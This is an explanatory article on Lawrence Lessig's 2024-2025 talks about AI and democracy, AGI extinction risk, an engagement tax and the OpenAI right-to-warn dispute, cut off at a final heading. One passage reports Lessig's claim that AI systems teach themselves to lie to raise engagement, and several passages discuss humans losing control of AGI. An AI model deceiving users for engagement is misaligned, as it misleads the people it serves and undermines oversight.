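# Lawrence Lessig's interviews and talks on AI safety, 2024–2025

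## Who is Lawrence Lessig, and where did he speak about AI?

Lawrence Lessig is an American legal scholar and a professor at Harvard Law School who made his name in internet law. *AI and elections with Professor Lawrence Lessig* (2024), a London School of Economics podcast, introduces him with The New Yorker's phrase "the most important thinker on intellectual property in the internet era". In 2024 and 2025 he gave a series of interviews and lectures on whether people could lose control of advanced artificial intelligence, who may warn the public, and whether a democracy can govern the technology. By mid-June 2024 he was also acting as a lawyer for fifteen former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, according to the San Francisco news site Gazetteer SF.

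Some terms recur in these talks. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI that matches people across most intellectual work. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, then run and alter them without the developer's servers or permission.

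SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have imposed safety duties on developers of frontier models. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* calls liability for catastrophic harm the bill's most controversial provision. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The dispute over OpenAI became public in May 2024, when, according to Gazetteer SF, Vox first reported on the non-disparagement agreements that the company asked departing employees to sign. In June, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published a letter stating that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk.

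### Code, copyright and money

Lessig's best-known idea is that software regulates people much as law does. In a public conversation with the journalist John Battelle in February 2024, which Battelle published as *Why Can't We Regulate the Internet Like We Regulate Real Space?*, Lessig traced the idea to a 1996 discussion at Yale Law School about the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that limits searches. The participants recognised that the internet's architecture did as much to grant or remove freedom online as law, the Constitution or social norms. His book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) developed the idea under the slogan "code is law".

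Software controls behavior more like a lock than a law. A law against entering a room threatens punishment afterwards, so a determined person can still enter and accept the penalty. A lock works beforehand, on everyone, and needs no police. Similarly, if a service demands a verified name, nobody can speak anonymously on it, whatever the law says about anonymous speech. Programmers and their employers make that choice, usually without a vote or a court. Lessig told Battelle that people overlook the equivalent rules offline. A bar that turns away anyone under 21 is applying a regulation, but it doesn't feel like one. Americans see a similar rule for a website as interference with something they were told to leave alone.

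Lessig next turned to copyright. Creative Commons offers authors free, ready-made licences that let others copy or adapt their work on stated terms. It was founded in 2001 and released its first licence in December 2002, according to its *Open Minds* (2021). In *Posts by Lawrence Lessig*, a series of letters on the organisation's history, Lessig acknowledges a debt to the free software movement, whose programmers publish their code for anyone to use and change. In an October 2023 interview, which AIPressRoom reposted under a headline about AI, TikTok and free speech, he recalled a copyright dispute of his own. A record label had ordered YouTube to take down his lectures on copyright because they contained music. He said the label threatened him, he sued, and it backed down.

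He applied this view to AI. In that interview, he said that training a model on published work should count as fair use (copying that needs no permission) because reading a book has never required a licence, and he called regulating AI through copyright "crazy talk". He was willing to consider a separate scheme to pay authors. Given this history, his July 2024 article in The Economist was notable for arguing that some AI models are too dangerous to give away. The Berkman Klein Center's *Not all AI Models should be Freely Available, Argues a Legal Scholar* (2024) summarises the article.

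Lessig's third subject is the influence of money on institutions. He told Battelle that he left Stanford for Harvard to study institutional corruption, meaning a dependence on money that turns an institution from its purpose without any bribery or crime. His example was research on mobile phone radiation, where phone companies are the leading funders. Young scientists in that field learn early which answers are welcome and may choose other questions, so the research no longer does what the public thinks it does. He applied the same diagnosis to Congress. APB Speakers' *Lawrence Lessig*, an agency biography, describes his 2015 attempt to enter the presidential race as a crusade for campaign finance reform under the motto "fix democracy first".

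These interests came together when Lessig represented Frances Haugen in the early stages of her case. Haugen had worked on safety inside Facebook and in the autumn of 2021 released a large set of its internal documents, the Facebook Files. Lessig told Battelle that the documents showed Facebook's engineers had tried hard to make the platform safer, for teenage girls among others, but that their proposals had gone up through management until someone at the top vetoed them. He attributed the vetoes to engagement, the user time and attention that a platform sells to advertisers. If that is right, hiring more conscientious engineers would not have helped. He concluded that the pressure for safety had to come from outside the market, through government.

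Congress did not act. Lessig said in the 2023 interview that Republicans and Democrats had broadly agreed after Haugen's testimony that it must, but that technology money flowing to the Democrats then split the parties. His interviewer, Nilay Patel, doubted that the agreement had ever been sincere. Patel argued that politicians on both sides knew the First Amendment, which protects speech from government, would block most of what they proposed, but found the threat of a law useful for pressing platforms to favour their own party. Lessig accepted that this had happened in 2016 and 2020. Both explanations could be true, and neither man offered evidence favouring one over the other.

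### The appearances of 2024 and 2025

The published records of the talks vary in detail. Battelle published a long transcript of his conversation with Lessig, generated by AI and then edited, so readers can follow Lessig's reasoning step by step. Gazetteer SF and the AI policy newsletter Transformer each published an article built around quotations. Transformer's article, *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, is undated, but the newsletter announced it in its issue of 5 July 2024, so it dates from late June or early July.

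Other hosts posted recordings with a short description and no transcript. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, did this with *Larry Lessig on the Right to Warn of AI Dangers* (Frazier, Lessig and Patja, 2024), and the LSE did it with its podcast and with the lecture *What AI is doing to America's democracy* (Lessig, 2024). The TEDx talk from Berlin was released several times. Lessig put it on his own podcast in August 2024 as *How AI Could Threaten Democracy*, TED released it that November as *How AI could hack democracy*, and the podcast TED Tech reissued it in February 2025. There are also videos of a Stanford class, *AI and Democracy* (Lessig, 2024), and of a conference keynote with the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, *AI and Democracy with Lawrence Lessig and Moshe Y. Vardi* (Digital Humanism, 2025).

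| Date | Host | Format | Subject | Published as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Battelle, for Northeastern University | Public conversation | The internet's business model, AI and weak government | Full text, edited |
| Mid-June 2024 | Gazetteer SF | Press interview | Former OpenAI employees' freedom to speak | Article with quotations |
| 25 June 2024 | Lawfare, Kevin Frazier | Podcast | A right to warn of AI dangers | Audio, no transcript |
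| About 1 July 2024 | Transformer | Press interview | Open-weight models | Article with quotations |
| 22 August 2024 (podcast), November 2024 (TED) | TEDx Berlin | Talk, 19 minutes | AI as a threat to democracy | Audio and video |
| 13 September 2024 (posted) | Stanford, economics and computer science | Class | Democracies and corporations as "analog AI" | Video |
| 15 October 2024 | LSE | Lecture, 87 minutes | AI and the 2024 US election | Recording, no transcript |
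| 28 October 2024 | LSE, The Ballpark | Podcast, 46 minutes | AI, elections and citizens' assemblies | Audio, no transcript |
| 8 September 2025 (video) | Digital Humanism, Claudia Zettel | Keynote, 73 minutes | AI and democracy | Video |

Lessig also spoke to journalist Alex Kantrowitz's publication Big Technology in July 2024, and to the New York radio station WBAI, which posted its interview in June 2025.

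### Where he stood in 2023

A year before the OpenAI case, Lessig was talking mostly about elections. In *How AI Could Take Over Elections*, a June 2023 article in Scientific American, Lessig (2023) warned of an AI-driven campaign that could be all things to all people. On 14 September (Tang, 2023), he visited Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, whose ministry published the transcript as *Conversation with Lawrence Lessig, Ching-Yi Liu and Isabel Hou*. When Tang asked what he would say in his lecture that weekend, Lessig replied, "Well, basically, AI will end democracy," by which he meant within the coming election cycle.

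He described the mechanism more fully to Patel, who hosts The Verge's podcast Decoder and released the interview on 24 October 2023. Patel distinguished the algorithms that choose what a user sees on a social platform from the newer generative AI that writes text and fakes speeches. Lessig expected the two to work together, with a language model writing the material and the recommendation engine, which has already learned what each person is open to, targeting it. "It's like shotguns that have guidance missiles on top of them," he said. He thought foreign governments would make 2024 ten times as dangerous as 2016 or 2020, with China using Taiwan's January election as a dry run. He also believed the tools would work better in America because AI handled English better than Taiwan's Chinese. He cited no test for either claim.

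Lessig gave both hosts the same hypothetical, in which China invades Taiwan and TikTok begins to promote Americans who think the invasion is reasonable and suppress those who are outraged. Every speaker is real and the posts need not be false, so a ban on fakes would not cover any of this. Lessig said most American lawyers would regard the choice of what to promote as editorial judgement, which gets the First Amendment's strongest protection.

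For simpler harms, Tang pointed to a Taiwanese law. If Facebook learns that an advertisement is a deepfake scam and fails to tell users, its parent company Meta is liable for the full amount they then lose. Tang said that Meta had become much more responsible once the law passed. For foreign manipulation, Tang proposed ignoring the content and treating the behaviour as a cyberattack to detect and cut off. Lessig doubted that any of this would work in the United States. He said that Taiwan was small and had capable people in government, while Congress was "a broken institution". Montana was sued as soon as it banned TikTok, and he said that such suits take five years and that courts suspend the law in the meantime.

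Patel had a more personal objection. Lessig's early work had argued for looser control of speech, and now he seemed to want tighter control, which looked like "the flip". Lessig disagreed. He still opposed letting the government decide what people may say, but he denied that an algorithm was a speaker in the relevant sense. Newspaper editors apply values and some understanding of the world when they pick an article. In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica found that Facebook was offering advertisers a category called "Jew haters", which had been created by the company's AI rather than by a person. This is a fair reply about feeds, but it is much weaker for the other case Patel raised, in which Vladimir Putin comes to Florida and asks a chatbot for lies about an election, because there a person does intend the lie. Lessig conceded that current doctrine would probably protect such lies, but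 he pointed to a ruling by Brett Kavanaugh, from before he joined the Supreme Court, that allowed limits on campaign spending by some foreigners living legally in the country.

Lessig had little hope that regulation could repair the media. He thought American campaigns would stop paying for AI-generated content at once if their treasurers had to swear, under penalty of perjury, that they had bought none, but this would do nothing about foreign campaigns. He therefore wanted to move some decisions to citizens' assemblies, which he considered safer. In these, a randomly chosen, representative group hears balanced evidence, deliberates and recommends a decision. Harvard's new Applied Social Media Lab, to which he belonged, was about to acquire a platform for online deliberation and give it away.

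Even then, Lessig did not talk only about elections. With Tang, he brought up AGI himself and guessed there were "maybe two years at the most" to deal with the threat. He asked whether governments could require controls inside AI chips, given that one company designed them and three made them. Tang thought that would gain perhaps two years, since a good laptop could already run models that were better than the free version of ChatGPT. Lessig then asked whether the spread of open models was itself part of the danger. Tang compared it to cryptography, where a restriction leaves only bad people with the tool, and Lessig said he wasn't proposing one. With Patel, he spent a few sentences on the subject near the end and repeated, secondhand, a remark by a senior developer at an AI company: "My kids are not going to see high school."

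## Why does he think democratic government is unable to control AI?

Lessig's fears about the 2024 election came from a more general worry, which he had already raised with Tang in 2023. He doubted that a democracy could govern AI because of its record with corporations. In the conversation, which the Ministry of Digital Affairs published, he said corporations had taken over American politics by corrupting campaign funding. He asked why anyone would expect the country to do better against AI, "which will be smarter and better".

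### Analog AI and digital AI

Lessig told Battelle in February 2024 that people think of AI only as software, although they have long lived with something similar. He calls an institution that pursues a set objective by rational means an "analog AI." In his account, a democracy studies the world and acts to promote the public good, and a corporation does the same for profit or shareholder value. He drew on the political theorist David Runciman's book *The Handover* in his Stanford class that year, according to Recall's machine-generated summary, *Stanford ECON295/CS323 I 2024 I AI and Democracy, Lawrence Lessig* (2024).

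Lessig thinks that when a corporation's objective conflicts with a democracy's, in America the corporation wins most of the time, because corporations help pay for elections, often through super PACs (political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums). People usually assume the opposite, because a democracy has police and prisons. Digital AI also has an objective, such as keeping users on a platform, and he expects it to pursue that objective far more efficiently than an institution can. He concludes that if a state cannot control corporations, it will not be able to control AI, which acts faster.

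Lessig gave Battelle the example of TikTok. Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez used her first TikTok video to oppose regulating the app while American companies faced no privacy law. Lessig could not believe that this was the real issue, and he said he soon confirmed that technology companies were putting huge amounts of money into politics to head off regulation. He gave no figures and said nothing that links the money to her position, which is reasonable on its face.

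The general claim has better evidence. Early in 2025 Lessig appeared on a Harvard Kennedy School podcast whose host, Ralph Ranalli, described a study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They followed nearly 1,800 policy proposals over 30 years and found that wealthy people, corporations and business groups usually got their way, while ordinary citizens had almost no influence. Lessig's fellow guest, the democratic theorist Archon Fung, added that lawmakers ignore most of the public when its opinions differ from those of the wealthy, but that the two groups often agree. Fung also thought that Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign had probably outspent Donald Trump's, so money does not simply buy elections.

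Lessig told Battelle that corporations can stop the government from doing almost anything, though they cannot get it to do whatever they want. At Stanford he used the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's term "vetocracy" for a system in which a few actors can block a decision. A federal bill needs the House, the Senate and usually the president, and must then survive the courts, so its opponents can stop it at any of these stages. Lessig pointed to climate change, on which Congress had 40 years of solid data and still, in his view, dealt with only a tiny fraction of the problem. He thought AI would be harder because an AI takeover sounds like science fiction to most people.

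This argument is about the United States today. Lessig said that heavy regulation and strong unions had allowed growth and equality to rise together between about 1950 and 1985. He envied European governments' ability to act, though he thought their laws were stupid. Tang, whose government had made Meta liable for scam advertisements, believed that American states could still act, and named California as an example.

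The comparison with corporations also conflates a government's failure to control a company with a company's failure to control its own system, and the two need different remedies. According to Recall, Lessig said at Stanford that corporations aspire to control digital AI but are often less effective at it than they would like. If companies can control their systems, the problem is the familiar one of regulating business, but if they can't, even a Congress free of corporate money would be ordering them to do something nobody yet knows how to do.

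### Human weakness and the advertising business

Lessig draws on Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who campaigns against addictive technology. Harris argues that AI gains control when it overcomes human weakness, which happens well before it exceeds human strength. Discussions of AI risk often focus on the later point, when machines become more intelligent than people. Lessig's example was doomscrolling. A feed can hold a user's attention for three hours without being cleverer than the user, by trying millions of posts and keeping the ones that person cannot resist. Lessig applied the same reasoning to democracy, which AI could damage by exploiting its existing weaknesses.

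This is why Lessig could argue in his TED talk that the world had already passed a point, short of AGI or superintelligence, that deserved much more attention. His argument doesn't depend on a forecast about future models. But "control" is a strong word for what a feed does, and Lessig gave Battelle no evidence of how often keeping people on an app for longer than they intended changes how they vote. He also said that AI systems were teaching themselves to lie because lying increased engagement, but named no study.

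Advertising matters to Lessig's argument because it sets the platforms' objective. He called its adoption the most significant moment in the internet's history. In the 1990s many people expected readers to pay for pages with micropayments of a fraction of a cent, but processing each payment would have cost far more than the payment was worth. Advertising solved this because advertisers paid for readers' attention. Publishers hoped the best material would attract the best advertisements, but platforms found that engagement mattered instead, whatever produced it.

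He compared the result to processed food, whose makers find that the most addictive products sell best, though they do not set out to make anyone ill. He retold a story from the book *Salt Sugar Fat* about executives who tried to turn Kraft into a healthy food company, lost market share and then lost their jobs. He concluded, as with Haugen's documents, that restraint has to come from government.

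The same business also weakens the government, because its feeds divide the voters who might have demanded the laws that money blocks. In the Stanford class, Lessig described an age of "broadcast democracy", from the 1960s to the mid-1980s, when most Americans got their news from three television networks. Researchers using new polling methods found that the public responded rationally to what it heard. Cable television and then the internet divided the audience, until the people still watching news were mostly partisans and the channels catered to them. In a July 2025 lecture in Beijing, he said that advertising-driven companies had undermined the public's shared understanding of key facts without meaning to, according to Peking University Law School's *Lawrence Lessig on the Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

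In Lessig's account, the decline began with cable television, decades before modern AI. Hu Ling, a discussant in Beijing, said AI amplifies structural problems that the internet already had. Another discussant, Zhang Linghan, said people in China worry less about AI's political effects and focus more on its practical value. The argument fits some kinds of AI better than others. Lessig told the Stanford students that ChatGPT's income came from subscriptions, which might align it more closely with its users' interests, although advertising could slant what a chatbot tells people.

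### The 2% argument

Lessig also gave Battelle an argument for regulation that doesn't involve advertising. He said AGI researchers see a 20 to 40% chance that humans lose control of AGI and it then wipes out humanity. Even if that estimate were ten times too high, he said, the remaining 2% would be reason enough to regulate aggressively.

This is an expected-loss argument, which multiplies the size of a loss by its probability, as an insurer does. The table uses a world population of 8 billion and leaves out future generations. Including them would make every figure larger. The last column shows what a law would save if it removed one tenth of the risk.

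| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved by cutting the risk by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.2 billion | 320 million |
| 20% | 1.6 billion | 160 million |
| 5% | 400 million | 40 million |
| 2% | 160 million | 16 million |

Lessig's starting figures are high for the field. In late 2023, a few months before he spoke, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that bad. Some researchers talk as Lessig reported, but they are not typical. His fallback of 2% is much easier to defend because it is below the median. All of these numbers are judgments, not rates calculated from past cases, and expertise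 in building AI doesn't necessarily make someone good at forecasting.

The risk justifies a law only if the expected loss the law prevents outweighs its drawbacks. Lowering the probability from 2% to 1.8% would save 16 million lives in expectation, which would justify very large drawbacks. If a law didn't lower the probability, it would save nobody, and it might do harm by moving development to a country with weaker rules or delaying the benefits Lessig expects in energy and cancer treatment. He did not say how much he thought regulation could lower the risk.

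Battelle then asked him to imagine a magic wand that would enforce one elegant new regulation. "I can't do it. I don't think there is such a thing," Lessig replied, and added that "we're screwed" unless democracy can run differently. This fits the rest of his argument, because a well-drafted law is little use if the legislature cannot pass it. But he did not say what the aggressive regulation he called for should contain. He became more specific within months, when he backed SB 1047.

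Other scholars doubt that regulation is the right response. Stanford HAI's *The Digitalist Papers* (2024) summarises twelve essays on AI and democracy, one of them by Lessig. In another, the economist John Cochrane argues that the threat to democracy is AI regulation rather than AI, and that free competition in the media, civil society and academia will correct any ill effects, as it did with earlier technologies. That is a serious answer on misinformation, where people can notice a mistake and recover, but it does not work for extinction, because nobody would be left to make the correction. The legal scholar Nathaniel Persily worries that exaggerated claims about AI could destroy trust in all media and so do more damage than the occasional deepfake. Lessig's 2023 forecast that AI would end democracy within one election cycle is open to that criticism. Tang told Lessig about a similar split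 in an online discussion of AI governance, where half the participants thought talk of extinction would paralyse people and sound like crying wolf.

### A tax on engagement

The closest Lessig comes to a favourite regulation is a tax on engagement, aimed at the advertising business. In the version he gave Battelle, a platform would pay nothing for a user's first hour or so each day. The tax might be $1 at two hours, and would then rise more and more steeply until Facebook wanted the user to leave. MediaPost's *Harvard Firebrand Larry Lessig* reported in May 2024 that he gave a New Hampshire audience a simpler formula, in which the tax rises as the square of engagement, so two units of engagement cost the platform four units of tax.

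Squaring the user's time in the tax changes the platform's behaviour. Suppose a platform earns $4 in advertising for each unit of a user's time and pays a tax in dollars equal to the square of the number of units. It keeps $3 after one unit, $4 after two, $3 after three and nothing after four, so it does best by letting the user leave after two. Under a flat tax of $1 a unit, it would keep $3 for every extra unit and would still try to hold the user for as long as possible. One MediaPost reader proposed a different tax, a 1% levy on revenue to pay for school programmes, but the platform would still earn more from every extra hour.

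The tax treats an hour of chemistry lessons the same as an hour of abuse, and a platform could respond by making shorter visits more intense. When Battelle compared it to China's limits on children's gaming and said it felt un-American, Lessig answered that American towns already set opening hours for businesses and keep children out of some of them. An audience member brought up leaders who use platforms for power rather than profit. Lessig conceded that the business model did not fully explain them. A tax on that model would presumably not stop them.

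A tax on time also raises a constitutional question. Keller (2025), in *Regulated Democracy and Regulated Speech*, argues that legislators too often try to give the government power to set rules for online speech, and that courts have rightly struck such laws down. The tax has the advantage of not regulating what anyone may say. But Lessig recommends it partly because it would reduce divisive content, and a platform's lawyers would quote him to argue that it targets speech. Congress would also have to pass the tax, and Lessig says technology companies can block Congress. He admitted in New Hampshire that nobody in Washington could even utter the word "tax". Even if the tax improved social media, it would not help a developer keep control of an AGI.

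### Citizens' assemblies

Lessig therefore focuses more on changing how democracies make decisions. He told Battelle that elections take place in an "unprotected" space, where voters act on information that AI systems have selected to hold their attention. A citizens' assembly would move some decisions out of that space. Its randomly chosen members discuss an issue face to face, using information that both sides accept as fair. Lessig calls these assemblies citizen juries and considers them a deeply American idea, since the Constitution already trusts randomly chosen people with decisions about prosecution and guilt.

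He wrote *Protected Democracy* (Lessig, 2025) for the Stanford collection, and a law journal later published the essay. It sets out the proposal at length, advocating "protected democratic deliberation" as a safeguard against the weaknesses that AI will exploit. It identifies two of these weaknesses: polarisation and politicians' dependence on private money. The New York Times covered the collection on 24 September 2024 in Steve Lohr's article *Rethinking ‘Checks and Balances’ for the A.I. Age*. The article presented Lessig's idea as a way to move some issues forward outside the existing political process, according to the Berkman Klein Center's notice of it.

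Lessig kept returning to AI's effect on democracy. In October 2024 he lectured at the LSE on AI and the American election with the school's president, Larry Kramer, a constitutional scholar, and discussed assemblies on an LSE podcast the same month. His keynote with Moshe Vardi, which Digital Humanism released in September 2025, was also about AI and democracy. Both the Kramer and the Vardi events are available as recordings, but there is no written account of any disagreement. In a February 2026 interview mainly about campaign money, On with Kara Swisher's *How to Knock Out Super PACs with Lawrence Lessig* (2026), he repeated his argument that engagement-driven AI is tearing democracy apart and that assemblies are the way to repair it.

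At Stanford he cited Iceland, Ireland and France, and acknowledged that their assemblies had succeeded to varying degrees. Ireland is his strongest example. A convention of randomly chosen citizens and politicians recommended same-sex marriage in 2013, and 62% of voters approved it in a referendum two years later. In Iceland a randomly chosen forum helped start work on a new constitution. Two-thirds of voters backed the draft in a 2012 referendum, but parliament never adopted it. France's climate convention of 150 citizens made 149 proposals, many of which the government dropped or weakened.

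Assemblies can reach sensible conclusions on divisive subjects, but ordinary politicians still decide what happens next. This is a problem for Lessig, who argues that money lets corporations block those politicians. If an assembly's decision isn't binding, a company can ignore the assembly and lobby the legislature afterwards. If it is binding, lobbyists can target the people who choose the question, the experts and the information. The three cases also came before today's generative AI, so they cannot show how well an assembly would withstand it. Members of a long-running assembly could be exposed to it on their phones when they go home between sessions.

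*AI and Democratic Publics* objects more broadly that research on AI and democracy has concentrated on random selection and deliberation, when it should look at enduring publics and how they shape collective behaviour. A group that meets for a few weekends and then dissolves cannot organise, remember or put pressure on anyone the way a union or a party can.

Cost is another obstacle, but Lessig thinks AI could help. He described to Tang a system that texts questions to a diverse group, uses AI to find common ground in the answers and sends it back for another round. In a trial on choosing start-ups, he said, the group's picks did twice as well as those of ordinary venture capitalists. Politics has no such simple measure of success. Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues (2025), in *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, an essay series to which Lessig contributed, accept that AI tools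 can identify real agreement across party lines, but warn that online democracy often fails when its designers put scale ahead of genuine deliberation. Lessig also told Battelle that he wasn't sure how the change could happen quickly enough.

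## What did he argue for OpenAI's former employees and about control of the company?

In February 2024 Lessig told Battelle that he could not name one regulation that would fix AI. By June he was making a much narrower argument, that the people who build AI systems should be free to warn the public about them. It grew out of a dispute over contracts at OpenAI.

### The exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to forecast AI progress. Roose (2024) reported in The New York Times that Kokotajlo had come to believe there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. He urged the chief executive, Sam Altman, to "pivot to safety". Kokotajlo said that Altman claimed to agree but that little changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024.

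OpenAI asked Daniel Kokotajlo to sign its standard exit papers, which included a non-disparagement agreement. If he refused, he stood to lose his vested equity, the stake in the company he had already earned. It was worth about $1.7 million, or some 85% of his family's net worth, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. He refused anyway. The agreement also forbade signers to mention that it existed, so the public found out only after someone declined to sign.

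Vox published the story on 17 May. The next day Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. According to AIWI, Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on the provision.

Lessig offered his services for free after the Vox story. Kokotajlo accepted and, as he said on the Times podcast Hard Fork, recommended him to others who felt the same way. In a June opinion article for CNN, Lessig called on AI companies to let their workers give warnings. The blogger Zvi writes in *OpenAI #8* that Lessig thought Altman's apology had distracted from a "legal blunder" by the company. Zvi doubted both that it was a blunder and that people had forgotten it.

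### The open letter

On 4 June Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven signed by name, but all four of the current OpenAI employees stayed anonymous. Three of the field's best-known researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. The signers asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

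- The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or punish such criticism by withholding vested money.
- It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a qualified independent organisation.
- It will support open criticism, including in public, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
- It will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. Until an adequate anonymous route exists, they remain free to go to the public.

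The signers wanted these promises because ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code as the most important existing law for staff at frontier AI companies. That section protects a worker who reports a violation of any law or regulation, but not a worker who reports a serious danger that no law forbids.

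Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, illustrate the gap with an imaginary company. A routine test shows that its new model can carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to evade, and misrepresents the test results in public. Because the company may not have broken any law, an employee fired for confidentially reporting the results to the government might have no legal remedy.

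Haugen had relied on securities law, claiming that Facebook misled its investors, but that route is uncertain for AI staff. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, told a Senate hearing in September 2024 that potential whistleblowers would not want to guess whether a danger was enough of a financial issue to qualify, as Bloomberg Tax's *AI Workers Seek Whistleblower Cover to Expose Emerging Threats* (2024) reported.

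Lessig told Roose that employees are "an important line of safety defense" and that fear of retribution would shut it down. He also compared a right to warn to fire alarms in schools. The comparison works well for dangers that break no law, since someone who pulls an alarm doesn't have to prove arson. It works less well for confidential information, because a company can't make a published secret private again the way a school can recover from a false alarm in a few minutes.

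### Vested equity as wages

Lessig based his case against the exit agreements on ordinary employment law. He told Gazetteer SF that California treats vested options as wages. An employer must pay a departing worker the wages already earned, so it can't withhold them until the worker signs a new promise to stay silent. Lessig called this "pretty clear" and expected OpenAI to clarify its position eventually.

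Lessig's argument about wages covers only equity that has vested. In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, shortly before he was due to receive equity worth close to $1 million. According to Zvi, the company offered him the equity if he signed the exit papers, and he refused. The equity had not vested, so Lessig's argument would not have helped him.

Lessig's clients still felt exposed. Kokotajlo had signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined, and cancelling the exit agreements would not release him from it. OpenAI had also told some former staff only that it "does not intend to enforce" the exit agreements, which is weaker than cancelling them. Another former employee, Jeremy Schlatter, was released from his non-disparagement agreement, but he thought he was still bound not to reveal that the agreement had existed, so he asked for permission before telling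 anyone.

Former employees who kept their equity could not be sure of selling it, because OpenAI is a private company and controlled the sales. In at least two rounds, it let current employees sell up to $10 million each and former employees only $2 million, according to CNBC reporting that Zvi quotes. OpenAI has since promised not to take the equity away.

Lessig declined, as almost any lawyer would, to tell Gazetteer SF what advice he was giving his clients or how much risk he thought Kokotajlo had taken by speaking on a podcast. His public confidence about wages is therefore little evidence of how dangerous he thought the confidentiality agreements were. He said he was considering legislation and a lawsuit, though he hoped OpenAI would free his clients voluntarily.

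In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, that the company's agreements illegally kept staff from warning regulators. The SEC has not disclosed whether it acted on the complaint. In November OpenAI told Bloomberg Tax that it had in May voided the non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees.

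### What had the staff seen?

Kevin Frazier interviewed Lessig for Lawfare on 25 June, and they discussed what a right to warn might cover and whether anyone needed one. The need depends partly on what the employees knew that the public didn't.

Alex Kantrowitz interviewed William Saunders, a research engineer who had left OpenAI in February, for Big Technology. Many people had speculated that Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, had seen an alarming breakthrough before voting to fire Altman in November 2023. Kantrowitz (2024), in *AI Employees Should Have a “Right To Warn” About Looming Trouble*, rejected this and concluded that safety staff had left because they feared the company, as it then operated, might overlook future dangers.

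Saunders told Kantrowitz that he didn't want to work for "the Titanic of AI", Futurism reported. People had called the Titanic unsinkable, and it had too few lifeboats. Marcus, in *Scoop*, also spoke to Saunders and two other former employees, who described broken promises and a loss of faith in Altman. He likewise found that their worry was not Q*, a rumoured OpenAI research project.

Casey Newton of Platformer thought the signers had offered too little evidence. The only specific complaint he found from Kokotajlo in the Times story was that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing, which used an early version of GPT-4, in India in 2022 before the safety board it shared with OpenAI had approved the model. Microsoft denied this. Newton also objected that the signers had surprisingly little to say about what safe development would look like in practice. He still thought AI companies' employees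 should be able to discuss the risks they saw.

Microsoft then withdrew its denial. Its spokesman told Roose that Bing had run a small test with an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand, though it was approved later. Kokotajlo's complaint was accurate but modest, since the known consequence was that Bing behaved strangely toward some users. The episode supports the view that safety procedures were weak, but not that OpenAI was hiding a dangerous discovery.

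On Hard Fork, which Newton co-hosts, Kokotajlo answered the demand for specifics by saying that public information was enough to show the dangers of AGI. This doesn't help the case for a right to reveal secrets, because it implies the public doesn't need them. Jacob Hilton, another signer, gave a better reason. He said outsiders could not tell whether an AI company was keeping its own safety commitments. He thought OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its written plan for testing and handling dangerous capabilities, was thorough. But if the company gave the responsible staff too little time to carry it out, they could report the problem only to the company.

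### The dispute over confidential information

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, agreed that whistleblower protections have to exist but called the letter "a serious error". He thought it would let safety staff disclose whatever they judged necessary, and that confidential information from a frontier lab could be dangerous. He also worried that it would damage trust. He said AI companies had let their staff talk openly about catastrophe as long as they kept company secrets, and product teams would stop inviting colleagues to sensitive meetings if they might later expose them.

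In reply, Amanda Askell of Anthropic described being asked for ethical concerns before a launch by colleagues who knew the answer might delay or stop it. This shows that a product team can welcome an internal critic, though Askell was not threatening to publish anything. Saunders and another signer, Daniel Ziegler, said the letter was meant to make companies create a reporting procedure that staff would use. A company that created one could avoid having its staff go public.

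The letter's wording partly supports both sides. Once an adequate procedure existed, staff would have to try it first, but until then they could go straight to the public. Although OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline, the signers wanted a procedure that also reached regulators and an independent organisation. So in June 2024 the letter's terms would have allowed much of what Achiam feared.

Zvi supported the other three requests but thought this one went too far, because no promise not to retaliate would be credible and the threat of leaks would do a lot of damage. He argued that in a true emergency an employee should break the rules and accept the consequences, though companies should at least agree not to sue. Employees would still face the other consequences under that approach, and Lessig wanted his clients to be able to speak without fearing them.

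Aschenbrenner's account, which is only his side of the story, suggests that internal reporting can be risky too. He said that he sent OpenAI's board a memo about weak security, and that the company later told him the memo was why it fired him instead of giving him a warning. The official reason was that he had leaked information.

### From company promises to law

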